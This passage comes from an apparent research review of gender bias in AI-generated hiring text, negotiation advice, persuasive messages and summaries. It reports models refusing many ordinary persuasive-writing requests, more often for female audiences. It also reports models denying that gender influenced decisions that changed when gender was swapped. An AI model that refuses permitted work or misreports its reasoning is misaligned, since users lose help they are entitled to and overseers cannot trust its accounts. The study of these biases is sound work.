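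Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, found gendered traits in GPT-5's answers. They gave the model 24 invented profiles of young Italian graduates, half of them women, and asked for a suitable job and three adjectives for each. They ran each profile three times, which produced 72 jobs and 216 adjectives, and sorted the adjectives into groups by hand.

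| Group of adjectives | Examples | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational and emotional | Approachable, empathetic, supportive | 27 | 11 |
| Leadership and influence | Influential, persuasive, ambitious | 13 | 25 |
| Practical and reliable | Determined, experienced, responsible | 21 | 37 |

The adjectives differed significantly by gender (p = 0.002), but the suggested jobs did not (p = 0.27). Each gender had only 36 job suggestions, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The result for adjectives is also less certain than its p-value suggests because three replies about the same profile are not independent, as Ullasci and colleagues acknowledge. The largest group of adjectives for men is only partly agentic, since it includes "experienced" and "responsible", which are hardly masculine traits.

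In a second experiment, Ullasci and colleagues gave GPT-5 114 real job advertisements and asked it to describe the ideal candidate, including whether that person was male or female. It chose a man 81 times. It more often described the women as communicative and empathetic, and the men as disciplined and decisive. But GPT-5 made every human resources candidate a woman and every candidate in operations and manufacturing a man, so some of the difference in traits may come from the jobs.

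Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-5, on recommendation letters for trainee surgeons. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the applicant was named Hannah or Eric. The letters for Hannah and Eric did not differ significantly in their share of agentic words (2.11% and 2.15%, respectively) or communal words (0.86% and 0.88%).

The letters for Hannah contained more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication. When Mao and colleagues repeated the test with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns, those three differences disappeared. The letters about women instead had more "prosocial" words, such as those about helping, a difference which the first test had not found. Each test compared about 30 measures, so one or two significant results would be likely by chance.

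### Possible reasons for the conflict

The choice of model does not fully explain these results, because Ullasci and colleagues found gendered adjectives in GPT-5's output in August and September 2025, while Mao and colleagues got balanced letters from it that October. Models do differ, however. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had significantly different scores for women and men on an "inclusivity" index, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 did not. That index doesn't count traits, so it can't show how these models would describe people.

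Language alone does not explain the results either, since neither the German résumés nor the English letters for surgeons showed a broad difference. German grammar does, however, give models more ways to signal gender, as with "Fachkraft".

The amount of information in the prompt fits the results better.

| Study | Information about the person | Gender cue | Difference in agentic or communal wording |
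|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and Chang | Little beyond race and occupation or department | Name and "male" or "female" | Yes |
| Ullasci and colleagues | Age, field and level of experience | "Male" or "female" | Yes |
| Leininger and colleagues | About 95 questionnaire answers | Name | None consistent |
| Mao and colleagues | How the applicant and letter writer know each other | Name and pronouns | None detected |

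A model that knows almost nothing about a person has to invent the person's qualities, and it can draw on stereotypes to do so. The questionnaires for the German résumés already listed skills such as empathy and good judgment, so the models had less to invent. Hossain and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 biographies to work from, and with neutral instructions they found only a tiny agency gap in the career plans it wrote. They used Wan and Chang's classifier, so the classifier alone doesn't explain the larger gaps found earlier.

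In 2023, however, Wan and colleagues found a gender gap even in letters based on full biographies. Newer models may be better at sticking to the facts given, but no study here tested old and new models on the same prompts. The tone of the request also matters. *What's in a Name?*, a set of three preregistered studies of ChatGPT's recommendation letters, used prompts that focused on achievement, on communal qualities or on neither. Kong and colleagues report that some of these prompts produced stereotypical letters and others the opposite.

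The measures also differ in sensitivity. When a model must give just three adjectives, a slight preference for "empathetic" over "ambitious" can change a third of the answer. In a 300-word letter, the same preference might change one word. Mao and colleagues calculated that their 30 pairs could reliably detect only differences of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed a difference of 0.27, the size implied by the 2023 letters. Their result rules out a large difference in GPT-5's letters, but not a small one.

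To separate these explanations, researchers would have to describe the same people to the same models both briefly and in detail, and score all the texts with each instrument.

### Scoring an answer that mentions no gender

All three instruments can be applied to a text that doesn't describe a specific person. The masculine word list that Wan and colleagues used matches six of the nine qualities in the startup answer: analytical, decisive, assertive, confident, aggressively persistent and competitive. Their shorter agentic list matches three, because it contains "assert", "confiden" and "aggress" but no entry for "decisive" or "competitive". Neither the communal nor the feminine list matches any of the nine. The answer is one-sided on both pairs of lists, but its score depends heavily on which list the evaluator picks.

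Words from the question can distort the count. The masculine list includes "lead", and the agentic dictionary that Mao and colleagues used includes "leader", so almost any answer about leadership would score as more masculine or agentic just for staying on topic. An evaluator would have to remove such words before counting.

Word lists also miss negation and context. "A good leader is not aggressive" contains an agentic word but advises against the trait. LIWC counts negations as a separate category but does not connect them to the words they negate. "Kind" counts as communal even in "the kind of leader who wins", and "force" counts as agentic in "sales force". A sentence classifier can use context, but an overall accuracy of 92% doesn't show how well it handles negation. It was also trained on biographies, which look quite different from advice such as "Listen before you decide". Researchers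 would need to check it against a few hundred sentences of advice labeled by people before relying on it.

Even an accurate word count is hard to interpret without a baseline. With paired prompts, the baseline is the answer about the other gender. An answer that doesn't specify a gender has no such counterpart, and an even split between agentic and communal words is a poor substitute. GPT-5's letters contained about two and a half times as many agentic as communal words for both Hannah and Eric, but the agentic dictionary includes general praise such as "excellent", so a high count is to be expected in a recommendation. The agentic share also varies by occupation in human writing. In Wan and Chang's data, the average share in human-written biographies ranged from 44% for female pastors to 85% for female painters.

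The most useful baseline would probably be human-written answers to the same question, of similar length. Suppose a model's answers about leadership contain 40 agentic and 10 communal words per 1,000, and the human answers contain 25 and 20. The odds ratio for agentic words is again (40/960) / (25/975), or about 1.63, but it now compares the model with people instead of men with women. For communal words it is (10/990) / (20/980), or about 0.5.

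Establishing this would take many answers, because a three-sentence answer can only have an agentic share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes a single score nearly meaningless. The human answers may also be one-sided, since people picture leaders as masculine. A model that matched them exactly would have an odds ratio of 1 and could still leave out most of what researchers or experts say about communal traits.

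## Advice and messages when only the person's gender changes

To test career advice with paired prompts, a researcher would:

1. Write a question that fixes every detail, such as the person's age, job and experience.
2. Make two versions that differ only in a gender cue.
3. Send each version to the model many times, in separate conversations.
4. Measure something in every answer, such as the recommended salary or the share of agentic sentences.
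5. Compare the averages for the two versions.

Researchers must repeat each prompt many times because models choose their words partly at random. The same prompt may produce a salary of $120,000 once and $125,000 the next time, so a difference between single answers to each version could be chance. With thousands of answers, a reliable difference must come from the cue, since nothing else in the prompts differs. But very large samples make even tiny differences statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its p-value.

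The cue can concern the user or someone else, such as the recipient of a message. Each kind of cue has its own complication.

| Cue | Example | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | "I am a woman", "my female coworker" | The model may treat it as a request to tailor the answer |
| Name or pronoun | Hannah or Eric, "she" or "he" | A name can also suggest race, age or social class |
| Writing style | "Maybe we could write an email?" or "Write an email" | Many men and women don't write in the style associated with their gender |
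| Voice | A female or male speaker | A voice also conveys age and accent |

Users may give such cues without meaning to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes models that assume a user is a woman because the user discusses a stereotypically female hobby, such as clothing design. In every model tested, stereotypes like this led to assumptions that conflicted with the user's stated gender.

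Researchers need to swap the genders and compare the answers, because a model's own report of whether gender mattered is unreliable. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), seven models had to support or reject a decision and report whether gender had influenced them. All seven changed some decisions when only the genders of the people involved were swapped, and in those cases they often labeled gender as having no influence.

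### Salaries and other terms of a job

Salary advice is easy to test because the answer is a number. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) compared salary advice with other tasks on four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B.

They first told each model that it was, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, and had it answer 1,800 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five were significant, and only two remained so after correcting for the number of tests. When users stated their sex and asked whether an answer was correct, the few significant differences all favoured women, whose answers the models accepted more often even when those answers were wrong.

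In the third task, the user stated an identity and asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, when chance would produce about 20. Sorokovikova and colleagues report that the models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men. Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between a man and a woman, and the rest concerned ethnicity or migrant status, so the total of 111 isn't a measure of gender bias. Still, a developer who had checked only the models' accuracy, as in the first task, would have found almost nothing wrong.

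Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, examined what else the models advised people to negotiate. Their first study used 6,000 open-ended questions, modeled on questions experienced professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. The user was a woman or a man, aged 35 or 45, who worked as a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant. The prompts included little other information, leaving the model to select what was important.

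Men received higher salary recommendations for every combination of age and job, by an average of $2,408. Advice on standard terms such as health and retirement benefits was much the same for both genders, but advice on other terms differed.

| Term | Share of mentions in advice to women | Share of mentions in advice to men |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare support | 80% | 20% |
| Parental leave | 69% | 31% |
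| Mental health support and wellness programs | 68% | 32% |
| Stock options or equity | 39% | 61% |
| Severance package | 36% | 64% |
| Client engagement | 11% | 89% |

These percentages measure how the mentions of each term were split by gender, not how many women received the advice. If childcare support had come up only 100 times, including 80 times in the 3,000 answers to women, fewer than 3% of those answers would have included it.

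For the second, stricter study, Born and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and methods, recording them in advance. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Only first names and pronouns indicated gender. They used several names for each gender, all stereotypically White, so that race would not affect the comparison. Each model recommended a target salary and a salary range, then ranked 25 terms by priority.

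All four models recommended higher targets for men. The pooled gap was $5,820, but the models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. Each model answered the same number of queries, so the pooled figure should be close to a simple average of the four gaps. That implies an average gap of about $2,900 for the two models in between, and about $2,500 for the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Born and colleagues advise readers to rely on the consistent direction and the separate gaps rather than the pooled figure.

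The recommended ranges were also wider for men, by $2,961 on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as advice to men to consider more possible outcomes. Part of the gap may follow from men's higher targets, if a model sets its range as a percentage of the salary.

The rankings differed for 24 of the 25 terms, with ten higher for women and 14 higher for men. The table gives the odds ratios for the largest differences. A ratio above 1 means the term tended to rank higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means higher for men.

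| Term | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Women |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Women |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Women |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Women |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | Men |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 | Men |
| Severance package | 0.73 | Men |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | Men |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | Men |

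Dividing 1 by a ratio below 1 puts both halves of the table on the same scale. For equity, 1 / 0.61 is about 1.64, so the lean towards men was about as strong as the lean towards women on flexible hours. The leans towards women on remote work and parental leave were stronger than any lean towards men.

Ranking also forces some of these differences. When remote work and parental leave move up a list of 25 terms, other terms have to move down, even if the model has no separate tendency to recommend equity to men. But the open-ended answers in the first study had no such constraint and showed a similar pattern for equity and severance. Wellness programs were the only term without a significant difference in the second study, so the first study's result for wellness did not clearly carry over.

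To test whether the differences followed traditional roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults to rate how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner (-10) or a caregiver (+10). They compared these ratings with how much more important the models had ranked each term for men than for women. The correlation was -0.71, meaning that the models tended to rank terms at the caregiver end of the scale lower for men than for women.

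The correlation is strong, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from -0.86 to -0.45, because it is based on only 25 terms, despite the 80,000 queries. The researchers found the same relationship in each of the four models, so one unusual model is unlikely to have produced it.

Born and colleagues measured priorities in a negotiation, not leadership traits. The two are related because client-facing work and a willingness to relocate can help someone reach a senior job, and the models recommended both more to men. But the researchers did not test whether anyone follows the advice. All the prompts were in English and concerned American jobs. The dollar figures apply only to the model versions tested, since developers often update their models.

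### Why each answer looks helpful

Parental leave and equity are both worth negotiating, and Born and colleagues describe the recommendations as "individually plausible yet systematically different". A woman advised to ask for flexible hours can't see what the model would have written to a man with the same job and experience. Born and colleagues point out that an employer usually has the data to compare the terms it offers men and women, whereas a job candidate would have to run an audit.

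The usual quality scores have the same limitation as the candidate, because each score is based on a single answer. Suppose a model advises a woman to ask for $150,000 and remote work, and a man to ask for $156,000 and equity. Both answers address the question, so both would score well on relevance. If the system has retrieved a negotiation guide that covers all these terms, both answers could also be fully faithful to it. A developer who compared the average scores for men and women would then find them equal and miss the difference in content.

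A human reviewer who read the answers one by one would do little better at spotting the bias. The reviewer might object to an answer that told a woman to forget about her salary, but nothing is wrong with a single list that puts parental leave third and equity ninth. The difference appears only when answers are compared, so a reviewer has to read them in pairs or count terms across many of them.

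### Messages to a man or a woman

In the negotiation studies, the gender belonged to the person seeking advice. People also ask models to write to someone else, and a manager might want a message that persuades an employee to take on a project. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* tested requests of this kind on 13 models:

- OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1
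- Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Tülu 3 70B, which is based on Llama 3.1
- DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1
- two sizes of Qwen3, and Qwen2.5-72B

The researchers took 150 requests for personal messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and inserted "female" or "male" before the recipient. Another 150 requests were for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience. An LLM judge compared the two replies in each pair on 19 categories of persuasive language and gave each category a score from -3 to +3 according to which reply contained more of it.

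The general pattern was the same across the models:

| More common in text for women | More common in text for men |
|---|---|
| Communal wording | Agentic wording |
| Appeals to emotion | Appeals to logic |
| Affection and politeness | Directness |
| Attention to the relationship | Attention to the task |
| Friendliness and compliments | |

In one pair, Llama 3.3 had to persuade a sibling to learn a language. The message to a brother emphasized careers and a new skill, while the one to a sister emphasized quality time together. Overall, human annotators also found Llama 3.3's replies more communal for women and more agentic for men, though they often disagreed about individual pairs.

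The political arguments differed more visibly. Llama 3.3 used "family" 62 times in arguments for women and 32 times in those for men. It used "freedom" 14 times for women and 35 times for men, and "innovation" 2 times for women and 27 times for men. An argument against a carbon tax cited the risk to the family budget in the version for women and the risk to jobs in male-dominated industries in the version for men.

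Three models also refused many of the requests for arguments, and refused more often when the audience was female. GPT-5 refused 85% of requests for a female audience and 69% for a male one, GPT-5-mini refused 64% and 53%, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 46% and 40%. The researchers left these models out of the comparison of arguments, but the refusals are also a difference between the groups, which an analysis of wording alone would miss.

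These results are harder to interpret because the instructions described the model as a skilled rhetorician "who knows how to persuade different target groups", and the requests for arguments specified the audience's gender. A model could reasonably take that as an invitation to write differently for men and women. Llama 3.3 evidently did so in the arguments, since 98% of those for women contained a word that identified gender, such as "woman", compared with 11% of its messages to women. The messages are therefore better evidence of what happens when a user mentions a person's gender in passing, although they came with the same instructions.

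The researchers repeated the message test in 15 other languages, including Danish, Japanese, Turkish and Vietnamese, but only with GPT-5-mini. The differences were mostly in the same direction, and their size was unrelated to an index of gender inequality in the countries where people speak these languages. The requests were in English, with an instruction to reply in the other language, so the model may have carried over an English-language stereotype. Users who write in Danish or Turkish could get different results.

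### When only the writing style differs

Most people don't begin a request by stating their gender, but some writing habits are more common among women or among men. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether these habits affect the help people get with professional documents. They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters.

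GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. The feminine-coded version had more hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives, and "we" in place of "I". The masculine-coded version was more direct. For example, a request for a visa cover letter began "Could you possibly help us out" in the feminine-coded version and "Write a cover letter" in the masculine-coded one. Van Koevering and Field sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all of which were old by 2026.

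Replies to the feminine-coded requests generally used shorter words and were easier to read, and GPT-4's replies were less formal. Van Koevering and Field call the effects of style large, but they do not appear large for GPT-4. In a follow-up experiment, the reading level of emails differed between the two styles by about 0.3 of an American school grade, and that of job applications by about 0.4. Van Koevering and Field also describe the replies to feminine-coded requests as shorter, but there was no significant difference in length for any type of document in the follow-up.

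Plain writing isn't necessarily worse, either, since a hiring manager may prefer a cover letter that is slightly easier to read. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare how the writers came across in 105 pairs of documents, nearly three quarters of them job applications. It rated the writers equally competent in 67 pairs, favoured the reply to the masculine-coded request in 25 and favoured the other reply in 11. This hints at a disadvantage for users who hedge, but the evidence is limited to one old model's ratings of its own output.

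The measure most relevant to agentic wording is "clout", a score for confidence and social authority. Neither clout nor politeness differed significantly between the two styles in any type of document. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that users who write in a feminine-coded style get less assertive text.

The rewritten requests were also rather artificial. On a five-point scale of realism, people rated the feminine-coded versions 3.35 on average, compared with 4.33 for the masculine-coded versions and 4.37 for real requests. In WildChat, only about 5% of requests contain a hedge and fewer than 1% contain a tag question, whereas the feminine-coded requests for emails averaged nine hedges each. The odd phrasing may explain some of the effect, so real differences between users are probably smaller.

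A simpler explanation is that the models imitate the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field reject this as a full explanation because the properties of a request, such as its readability, predicted at most 34% of the variation in the same property of the replies, and usually far less. But the difference between the two styles was small compared with the variation among replies, so even weak imitation could explain much of that difference. A further analysis found that features carried over from the requests, such as hedges, explained only part of it.

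Van Koevering and Field also tested names and found that adding an instruction to sign off with a man's or woman's name had no detectable effect on the complexity of the replies. Names did change the advice in the study by Born and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. A sign-off name only has to appear at the bottom of an email, while the name in a negotiation prompt identifies the person who needs advice. In addition, Van Koevering and Field measured readability and similar properties, which can stay the same when the content changes.

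Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use writing style as a proxy for gender. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the small Llama model. The classifiers identified the style of a request with 99% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 72%, and both worked best at the same layer of the network. But a layer can hold many unrelated kinds of information, and they conclude that the model stores style and gender largely separately. The effect of style may therefore have little to do with how the model represents gender, even if it affects women more often.

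### Whether tailored advice serves users

Some users want advice that fits their circumstances, which can include their gender. Born and colleagues consider the objection that the models are merely predicting what people want. If women on average care more about flexible work and men more about pay, advice that differs by gender would suit more people than identical advice.

The objection has some force, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men put flexibility before pay, and an adviser knows only a person's gender.

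| Advice | Suits women | Suits men | Suits people overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility first for everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Pay first for everyone | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Flexibility for women, pay for men | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ask each person first | Up to 100% | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

Advice based on gender suits more people than either kind of uniform advice, but it is still wrong for 40% of people. Asking each person would avoid those mistakes.

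Research on other kinds of personalization has found a similar trade-off. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles made five of seven models more accurate on average at matching people's values. The improvement came entirely from moving the answers closer to those of a typical member of each group, so they reflected individual differences less well. The paper recommends judging such systems by how well they preserve these differences as well as by their average accuracy for a group.

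Born and colleagues reply to the objection by noting that the users in their study had stated no preferences and mentioned no family. Applying a group average to such a person is what economists call statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They also argue that preferences depend partly on circumstances, such as who is expected to care for children. They cite research in which the difference between men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once the long-term cost in pay was clear. Advice that stresses flexibility but leaves out this cost could strengthen the preference it assumes.

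The reply is most convincing for salary targets. A preference for remote work might justify ranking remote jobs higher, but it does not explain why a woman should open with a lower figure for the same job. A defender could argue that women who ask for more risk disapproval, as research on stereotypes of women leaders would suggest. An adviser with that reason should state it so the user can decide whether to take the risk.

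The reply is weaker for persuasive messages, where the user did mention the recipient's gender and the instructions referred to target groups. But a user who writes "my female coworker" may only be describing who she is. Her interests would be a better basis for the message than her gender, and someone who knows her could say what they are.

Several researchers have proposed tailoring an answer to someone's identity only when the user wants that. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), which deals largely with race, recommends neutral assumptions in all other cases. It also acknowledges that if a model ignores identity when it is relevant to what a user wants, only people who roughly match the model's usual assumptions get suitable answers.

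In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) built a test around this rule for eight models that accept speech, including Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3. When speakers ask for a personalized answer, the model should use their gender, for example to choose between a men's and a women's razor. Otherwise, it should not prefer a stereotyped continuation of what they have said.

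The models could usually recognize a speaker's gender but made little use of it, even when asked to. Stating the gender in writing made them far better at tailoring answers on request, but it also made them choose stereotyped continuations more often when no tailoring was requested, by 4.7 percentage points for women and 3.4 for men. The less stereotyped models tended to be worse at requested tailoring. Making a model less sensitive to gender may therefore remove useful personalization along with the bias, and teaching it when gender is relevant is harder.

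### When both answers lean the same way

Paired prompts can't reveal a lean that both answers share, as in the example of Anna and Peter. If 80% of the sentences in each answer are agentic, the measured difference is zero, the same as if 50% were agentic in each.

| Agentic share for men | Agentic share for women | Difference | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
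| 85% | 75% | 10 points | 80% |
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | 50% |

The reason is simple algebra. Call the average share *c* and the difference between the genders *d*:

- share for men = *c* + *d*/2
- share for women = *c* - *d*/2
- share for men minus share for women = *d*

The average *c* cancels out, so collecting 80,000 answers instead of 80 gives a more precise estimate of *d* but no information about *c*.

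The results on negotiation and persuasion have this limitation too. The models could produce an odds ratio of 0.61 for equity whether they ranked equity near the top for both genders or near the bottom for both. In the persuasion study, the judge decided only which of two replies was more agentic, so a pair of forceful messages and a pair of gentle ones could get the same score.

A third version of the prompt with no gender cue helps to show whether the model changes its advice for men, women or both. Sorokovikova and colleagues included one in their salary test. If leadership advice is 80% agentic with no cue, 80% for men and 60% for women, the model treats the unspecified person like a man and changes its advice for women. But this comparison can't establish whether 80% is too high, because the advice given without a cue may also overemphasize agentic traits.

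The gap between genders can also shrink while the answers become more masculine-coded overall, as when the Llama 3 letters became more agentic for both genders. In advice on job negotiations, a model could treat everyone alike by recommending equity and relocation to all users and parental leave to none. This would disadvantage women as well as men who want time with their children.

Researchers could avoid much of this by publishing the shares for each gender as well as the difference. They often already have the data. The persuasion study collected 600 replies from most of its models, and researchers could score each reply separately for agentic and communal wording. The open-ended answers about negotiation could show how often the models mention childcare or equity to users of either gender.

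## Studies that measure quality and gender bias in the same outputs

If quality scores miss gender bias, texts that differ in bias should get similar scores. Researchers can test this by measuring quality and bias in the same outputs. The few studies that come close to this cover summaries, nursing plans, everyday advice, essay feedback and single sentences about occupations.

None of these studies covers leadership advice, so the size and direction of the biases they found may not apply to it. But the scores work the same way, so a metric that doesn't detect omissions in care summaries also won't detect them in answers about managers.

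### ROUGE and one-sided summaries

Summaries of social media posts suit this test because researchers can decide in advance how one-sided each summary is. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) built 21 summaries, each containing 15 tweets, from two sets of 50 tweets. One set was about the 2016 American presidential election and the other was about the #MeToo movement. The most lopsided election summaries contained only one side's tweets plus a few neutral ones. The #MeToo summaries ranged from 15 tweets by women and none by men to 14 by men and one by a woman.

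The quality measure was ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with human-made reference summaries, regardless of order. To measure fairness, six people rated each summary on a four-point scale without knowing who had written the tweets. A summary with 12 pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored nearly the same on ROUGE-1 as one with six of each.

Shandilya and colleagues also tried a score based on opinions. The six raters listed every distinct opinion in the tweets and judged how fully each summary represented each one. The researchers then used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to calculate how unevenly each summary covered the opinions. The table shows how both scores correlated with the fairness ratings.

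| Group of summaries | Number | ROUGE-1 and "very fair" ratings | Uneven coverage and "very unfair" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 3 neutral tweets each | 7 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Election, 5 neutral tweets each | 6 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| #MeToo | 8 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Shandilya and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that ROUGE cannot capture the bias readers perceive. ROUGE's correlations with fairness are moderate, and with only six to eight summaries in a group, none is reliably different from zero. The opinion score correlated more strongly with fairness, but the same six people gave both the opinion judgments and the fairness ratings, so some agreement was likely.

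Balanced references may also have helped ROUGE detect one-sided summaries. The references came from equal numbers of left- and right-leaning people for the election, and of men and women for #MeToo, so a one-sided summary would probably match some of them poorly. A benchmark with one reference per question lacks this balance, and who writes the reference can affect the scores. *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race* (2021) reports that summarisers scored higher when white men wrote the references.

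Raters' perceptions of fairness in the #MeToo summaries were unrelated to how many tweets came from men and how many from women. The raters mostly judged whether a summary covered the range of opinions. Equal numbers of male and female authors therefore don't guarantee balanced content. For example, an answer could quote five men and five women on leadership and still include only praise for decisiveness.

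Making summaries fairer seems to lower ROUGE scores very little. An earlier paper from the same team, *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), required summaries to include set shares of posts from each group, including men and women in the #MeToo data. ROUGE hardly fell, and in a few cases it rose slightly. This is good news for developers who want fairer summaries, but those who look only at ROUGE would have little reason to make the change.

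Someone still has to choose what share of a summary each group should get. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defines ratio fairness, in which a summary represents groups in the same proportions as its sources, and equal fairness, in which every group gets the same space. If men wrote 10 of 50 tweets and women wrote the rest, a 15-tweet summary would need three tweets by men for ratio fairness and seven or eight for equal fairness.

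Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. They report that it produced fairer summaries than strong competing methods while maintaining other important qualities. Their method aims at fairness both in each summary and across a collection, which can differ. If half the summaries of product reviews overstate the complaints and half overstate the praise, the collection looks balanced even though every summary is misleading.

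### Accurate summaries of care records

ROUGE compares a summary with a reference, but a care worker is more likely to ask whether the summary is true. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) examined summaries of real records from a London local authority. The records were social workers' descriptions, each 200 to 500 words long, of 617 older people. Llama 3 rewrote every record with the gender swapped, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and nothing else changed.

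Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5, from 2019, served as benchmarks. Rickman looked for bias in three ways:

- **Sentiment:** two programs scored how positive each summary was.
- **Themes:** word lists covered physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language.
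- **Words:** statistical tests identified individual words that a model used more for one gender.

Rickman considered a third sentiment program but dropped it because it scored the male and female versions of the original records differently. Without that check, bias in the program would have looked like bias in the summaries.

| Model | Sentiment | Themes | Words that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
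| Llama 3 | No difference | No difference | 0 |
| Gemma | More positive about women | More on health and appearance for men | 34 |
| BART | The two programs disagreed | More subjective language for men | 21 |
| T5 | Slightly more positive about men | No difference | 2 |

Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health for men than for women, 8% more on mental health and 10% more on appearance. It called men's cases "complex" 167 times and women's 105 times. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but wrote only that the woman had "health complications".

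Rickman did not calculate ROUGE or a full faithfulness score, but did use 54 medical terms to search for diagnoses that appeared in a summary but not in the original record. About 1.6 million checks turned up 18 such diagnoses. The summaries of women's records were therefore vaguer mainly because Gemma had left details out, not because it had invented details for men. "Health complications" is a true description of delirium and a chest infection, so using it would not lower a faithfulness score.

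Gemma's more positive tone about women could also harm them, because local authorities allocate care according to need and a cheerful summary may make the need look smaller. A developer who treated positive sentiment as a sign of quality would have wrongly concluded that the summaries about women were better.

The theme results are less certain than their p-values indicate, because the test treated every word as independent although many came from the same record. Part of the difference may also come from how Gemma opened its summaries. It used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it often began a woman's summary by saying what the text described. In a very short summary, this leaves less room for diagnoses.

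The finding of no gender bias in Llama 3 may not hold for other tasks. Rickman cites a study in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias than other models when summarising Wikipedia content.

### Expert ratings of nursing plans

People with clinical training might notice omissions that software misses. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing care plans for one scenario, in which a heart patient insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. Only the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence varied. Two researchers recorded which of eight themes each plan contained, and two senior nurses rated the quality of 500 plans from 1 to 5.

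The plans had a high average rating of 4.47, but plans for women were 10% less likely than plans for men to cover safety management and 14% less likely to cover staff training. The women's plans were also 14% more likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings.

| Quality rating | Average | Men's plans compared with women's |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.49 | No reliable difference |
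| Clinical applicability | 4.37 | No reliable difference |
| Safety | 4.55 | 0.34 points higher |

Safety ratings averaged roughly 4.7 for men and 4.4 for women, a substantial difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The expert ratings did differ here, though either average would look excellent by itself.

The completeness ratings did not reflect the gender bias, even though the plans for men and women left out different things. A rater can judge a plan complete without expecting it to discuss staff training.

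The article does not mention hiding the patients' sex from the nurses, so their own expectations may have influenced the safety ratings. The study also used a single scenario and a model that was old by late 2025.

Emotional support, a communal theme, appeared in 99.97% of the plans, regardless of the patient's sex. That emphasis is sensible for a distressed patient, and it suggests that GPT-4 readily includes communal content when the situation calls for it.

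### The amount of information in an answer

A model can also disadvantage someone by giving them less information. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, collected 434 real questions about education, jobs, investment and health from Reddit, Quora and MarketWatch. They made a male and a female version of each question and sent both to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model.

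They define gender entropy bias as a difference in the expected amount of information when the two versions ought to get equally informative answers. To estimate information, they used three formulas, in which *w* is the number of words in an answer, *t* is the number of different words, and *p* is each word's share of the total:

- Shannon entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*
- corrected type-token ratio = *t* / √(2*w*)
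- Maas index = (log *w* − log *t*) / (log *w*)²

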